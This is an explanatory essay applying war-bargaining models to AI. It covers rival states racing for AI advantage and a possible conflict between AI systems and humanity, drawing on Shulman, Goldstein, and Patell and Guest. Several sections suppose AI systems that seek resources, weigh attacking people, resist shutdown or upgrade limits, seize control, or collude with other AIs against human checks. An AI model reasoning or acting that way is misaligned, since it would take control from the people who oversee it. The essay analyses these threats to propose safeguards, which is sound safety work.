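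Peace is also easier if a rival is unsure that AI can give anyone such a large advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it for conquest. Suppose that in the two-round example the rising side's chance of winning might jump to 0.8 but might also stay at 0.2. Peace is then possible as long as the declining side thinks the jump is no more than two-thirds likely. A rival that gave each of these three claims an independent 80% chance would put the danger at about 51%, which is below that threshold. Modest reassurance could keep it there, though a state that feared for its existence might not be willing to base its decision on the average outcome.

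Even if the United States kept a promise to respect other states' survival, it could still demand better terms on trade, territory or technology. The declining state in Fearon's account fears such demands. It would have less to fear if it knew that its rival could never back them with force.

### When an AI would rather cooperate

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with people. Shulman (2010) replies in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that this threat is smaller when an AI might beat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try, because it would be giving up the benefits of cooperation for an uncertain chance of winning.

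The choice depends on what the AI expects from cooperation (C), from a successful attack (S) and from a failed one (F). If p is its chance of success, it gains from attacking when

p > (C − F)/(S − F).

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one is worth nothing. If people let the AI have 20 for cooperating, it gains from attacking once its chance of success passes 20%, and letting it have 60 raises that threshold to 60%. But each upgrade could raise its chance of success, and once the AI is 95% sure of winning, people would have to give it at least 95 to keep the peace.

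Shulman suggests building AI systems with wants that take few resources to satisfy, in case developers can't make them reliably safe. An AI that wanted only a fixed amount of computing time could get everything it wanted by cooperating. It would gain nothing more from a successful attack, so attacking wouldn't be worthwhile however likely it was to succeed. This protection wouldn't weaken as the AI grew stronger, because it depends on what the AI wants and not on what people could do to it. But developers would have to give an AI such wants reliably and keep them stable through later upgrades. An AI with modest wants might also seize control to make sure nobody could take away what it had.

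Shulman also proposes that people credibly commit to making cooperation nearly as good for a potentially threatening AI as successful aggression. But people have a commitment problem too, because an AI that cooperated while strong enough to threaten them might suspect that they would switch it off as soon as they found a safer replacement.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and have about as much power as humanity. He uses "war" broadly enough to include conflict with AIs that have no government, because loosely coordinated groups could fight as guerrillas do, especially in countries with weak institutions.

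He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, and neither side would have an earlier war to learn from. AIs and people might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Someone sure that AI would always be an obedient tool would put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to bargain.

Power would also shift quickly as AI systems improved, sometimes in sudden jumps. Two obvious subjects for negotiation are whether people may switch an AI off and whether it may upgrade itself, and both would directly change who was stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on upgrades. Fearon's model of gradual concessions suggests that the two sides might agree on very small upgrades without fighting, though each one would leave people weaker.

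If war did begin, the two sides might struggle to limit it. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought on a third country's soil and did not attack each other's territory. Enemies can settle on such limits without discussing them if there is an obvious place to stop, which game theorists call a focal point. Goldstein illustrates the choice with the following payoffs. The first number in each pair is the AIs' payoff, and the second is humanity's.

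| | Humanity fights a total war | Humanity fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AIs fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| AIs fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But with these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Armies often spare enemy civilians because their own side has civilians to protect. AI systems might have none, and the data centres they depend on might be in human cities. Without the usual limits on fighting, each side would have less reason to expect restraint from the other.

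Goldstein's argument works best for AI systems that already control weapons, money or factories. While AI runs on machines that people can switch off, people could win a conflict with few losses. If they knew that an AI would become hostile and much stronger, they would do better to stop it now, as in the two-round example. In practice they wouldn't know this, the AI would be useful to them, and a rival country might keep developing AI if they stopped.

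At the other extreme, Goldstein says that the bargaining model has no application once AI is vastly stronger than people. People don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, because the ants can't make it costly. In the second round of the example, the most that the weaker side can count on is

100 × (1 − q) + the cost of war to the stronger side.

If the stronger side is certain to win a war but would lose 10 units of value by fighting, it would concede at most 10 to the weaker side to avoid one. If it would lose nothing, the weaker side is guaranteed nothing. An agreement could then last only if something else supported it, such as the stronger side's own preferences or a mechanism that the stronger side couldn't switch off.

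### Slowing AI down

Goldstein's main remedy for shifts in power is to limit how fast AI improves and to stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. Extending the two-round example shows how a slower shift helps. If the same 200 is split into four rounds of 50, and the rising side's chance of winning climbs from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, peace can now give the declining side 150, the same as fighting at the start. If there are eight equal rounds and the chance climbs in seven smaller steps, peace can give the declining side about 153, which makes peace the better choice for it.

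Slowing the shift in power gives the two sides more chances to make payments before it has gone too far, but the rising side still ends up with a 0.8 chance of winning a war. A slower shift can therefore prevent a war without protecting the weaker side once the shift is complete.

A lasting cap would do more, because it would keep AI from reaching the point where it no longer depended on people or faced a threat from them. In the two-round example, any cap that kept the rising side's later chance of winning below 0.6 would preserve peace. The rising side can also benefit from limiting its own strength. Fearon found a precedent in European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains so that they would not attack it.

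Keeping the cap in place is the hard part, because each state would gain from secretly breaking it, and counting chips would not reveal gains from better software. Governments can punish a small violation while they are still roughly equal in power, but a large one might make the violator too strong to punish. A cap on AI systems with their own aims has the same weakness, since people can enforce it only while they control the chips, the electricity and the off switch. In both cases, inspectors would have to catch violations early, while the cap can still be enforced.

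### Measuring what AI can do

Better measurement would address the disagreements about strength that Goldstein expects. He recommends tests of abilities that matter in a conflict, war games that involve AI systems, and more research into how the systems make decisions. This could help people avoid a war they wrongly expected to win.

But measurement doesn't solve the commitment problem. In the two-round example, both sides know the odds exactly and still fight. More information can even start a war. Suppose the declining side thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's odds will jump to 0.8. Peace can give it 160 on average, more than the 150 it expects from fighting. If a perfect test then shows that the jump is coming, the value of peace falls to 130 and the declining side attacks. If the test shows no jump, peace is safer than before. The test would therefore raise the chance of war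 from zero to one half.

Powell finds a similar pattern in the 1930s. At first, British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions to try to satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became increasingly confident that no concession they could accept would be enough, and Britain then went to war.

Measuring AI abilities early is safer than measuring them late because it leaves time to arrange a cap or some other protection. Once the stronger side no longer needs the weaker one, the weaker side can use an accurate measurement only to learn how bad its position is. Before then, measurement matters a great deal because nobody can enforce a limit on abilities they can't detect.

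### Property and contracts for AI

States that trade with each other have more to lose from war. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts so that they too would gain from peaceful trade. He and Peter Salib develop this proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024).

In the two-round example, suppose that peace in the second round would also bring trade worth 20, which a war would destroy. The most the declining side can get from peace then rises from 130 to 150, just enough to make it indifferent between peace and war. Earlier trade would also make the declining side less eager to attack, but only future trade gives the stronger side a reason to keep its word.

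How long an agreement holds depends on what people can still offer. An AI that needs engineers, electricity or human customers loses something by attacking. If machines can do all the work that growth depends on, as in Restrepo's model, trade with people might be worth very little to the AI, while their land and energy could be worth a great deal. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but that gain may be smaller than what the AI could get by taking everything.

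Owning property would also make AI systems stronger. In the earlier formula, suppose ownership doubles what an AI gets from cooperation, from 20 to 40, so it gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 40%. If the AI also uses its property to buy servers and robots that raise its chance of success from 15% to 50%, it has a reason to attack that it lacked before. Drago and Laine want to ban AI systems from owning assets partly to keep people in control. Goldstein's proposal might reduce an AI's motive to fight while increasing its ability to, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger. Limits on how much an AI could own and what it could buy would help only as long as people could enforce them.

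People might keep their rights after losing power if AI systems also needed property law to deal with one another. An AI that helped to rob people might worry that other AIs would rob it next. But European settlers in Australia and North America upheld property law among themselves while they took land from the people already living there. AI systems could likewise respect each other's property and ignore everyone else's, unless the same rules protected both groups and it was hard to exclude one.

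Goldstein also considers making AI systems citizens of democratic states, or giving them a separate democratic state, because democracies rarely fight one another. He suggests that an AI state might have its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, which would give both sides a clear border to respect. But a border would not stop a much stronger neighbour from crossing it. Citizenship would tie AIs to existing countries and might discourage them from uniting against people. If AIs could be copied cheaply and each copy had a vote, though, they could soon legally outvote everyone else.

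### Promises that machines enforce

A promise could still hold after one side has lost power if keeping it didn't depend on that side's ability to punish violations. Patell and Guest describe several speculative ways to build a promise into technology. A weapon might fire only after an attack, or disable itself outside a permitted area. A system that detected a first strike by its own country could automatically cut off power to that country's military data centres. AI models could refuse to help conquer another state, whoever gave the order.

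The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Governments still had to apply the sanctions. A machine could apply a penalty instead, but a false alarm might then disable the defences of a country that had done nothing wrong.

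Rivals would need to confirm that each known AI system had the promised limits and that no secret system lacked them. Checking for secret systems might require inspectors to track large amounts of compute throughout a country. A model that passed inspection might not stay safe, because anyone with access to its parameters can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Even an AI that never helped with an attack could invent a material or sensor that people later used in one.

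The limits would also have to survive upgrades. An AI that refuses to attack might help build a successor that doesn't refuse. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could agree to help build only successors with the same limits. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the limits on intact, they would survive ten generations about 60% of the time, or about 90% of the time if the chance were 99%. Patell and Guest also warn that a rule nobody can remove would be dangerous if the people who wrote it had made a mistake or had chosen it to serve themselves.

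The same approach could in principle work between people and an AI with its own goals. The AI could change those goals so that it valued what it had promised to protect. It would then keep the promise even after people could no longer punish it, because breaking the promise would no longer serve its goals. But people would have to confirm that the change was real and permanent, which is much harder than reading a contract.

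AI systems might find it easier to make such promises to each other. Two systems that could inspect each other's programs, or that were copies of the same model, might trust commitments that people couldn't check. That could prevent wars between countries that rely on AI. It could also help AI systems from rival companies act together, which would weaken one of the main obstacles to an AI takeover. People would gain from verifiable commitments only if they, or AI systems they had good reason to trust, could check them. People would also have to insist on these checks while they could still refuse to hand over the chips, factories and weapons.
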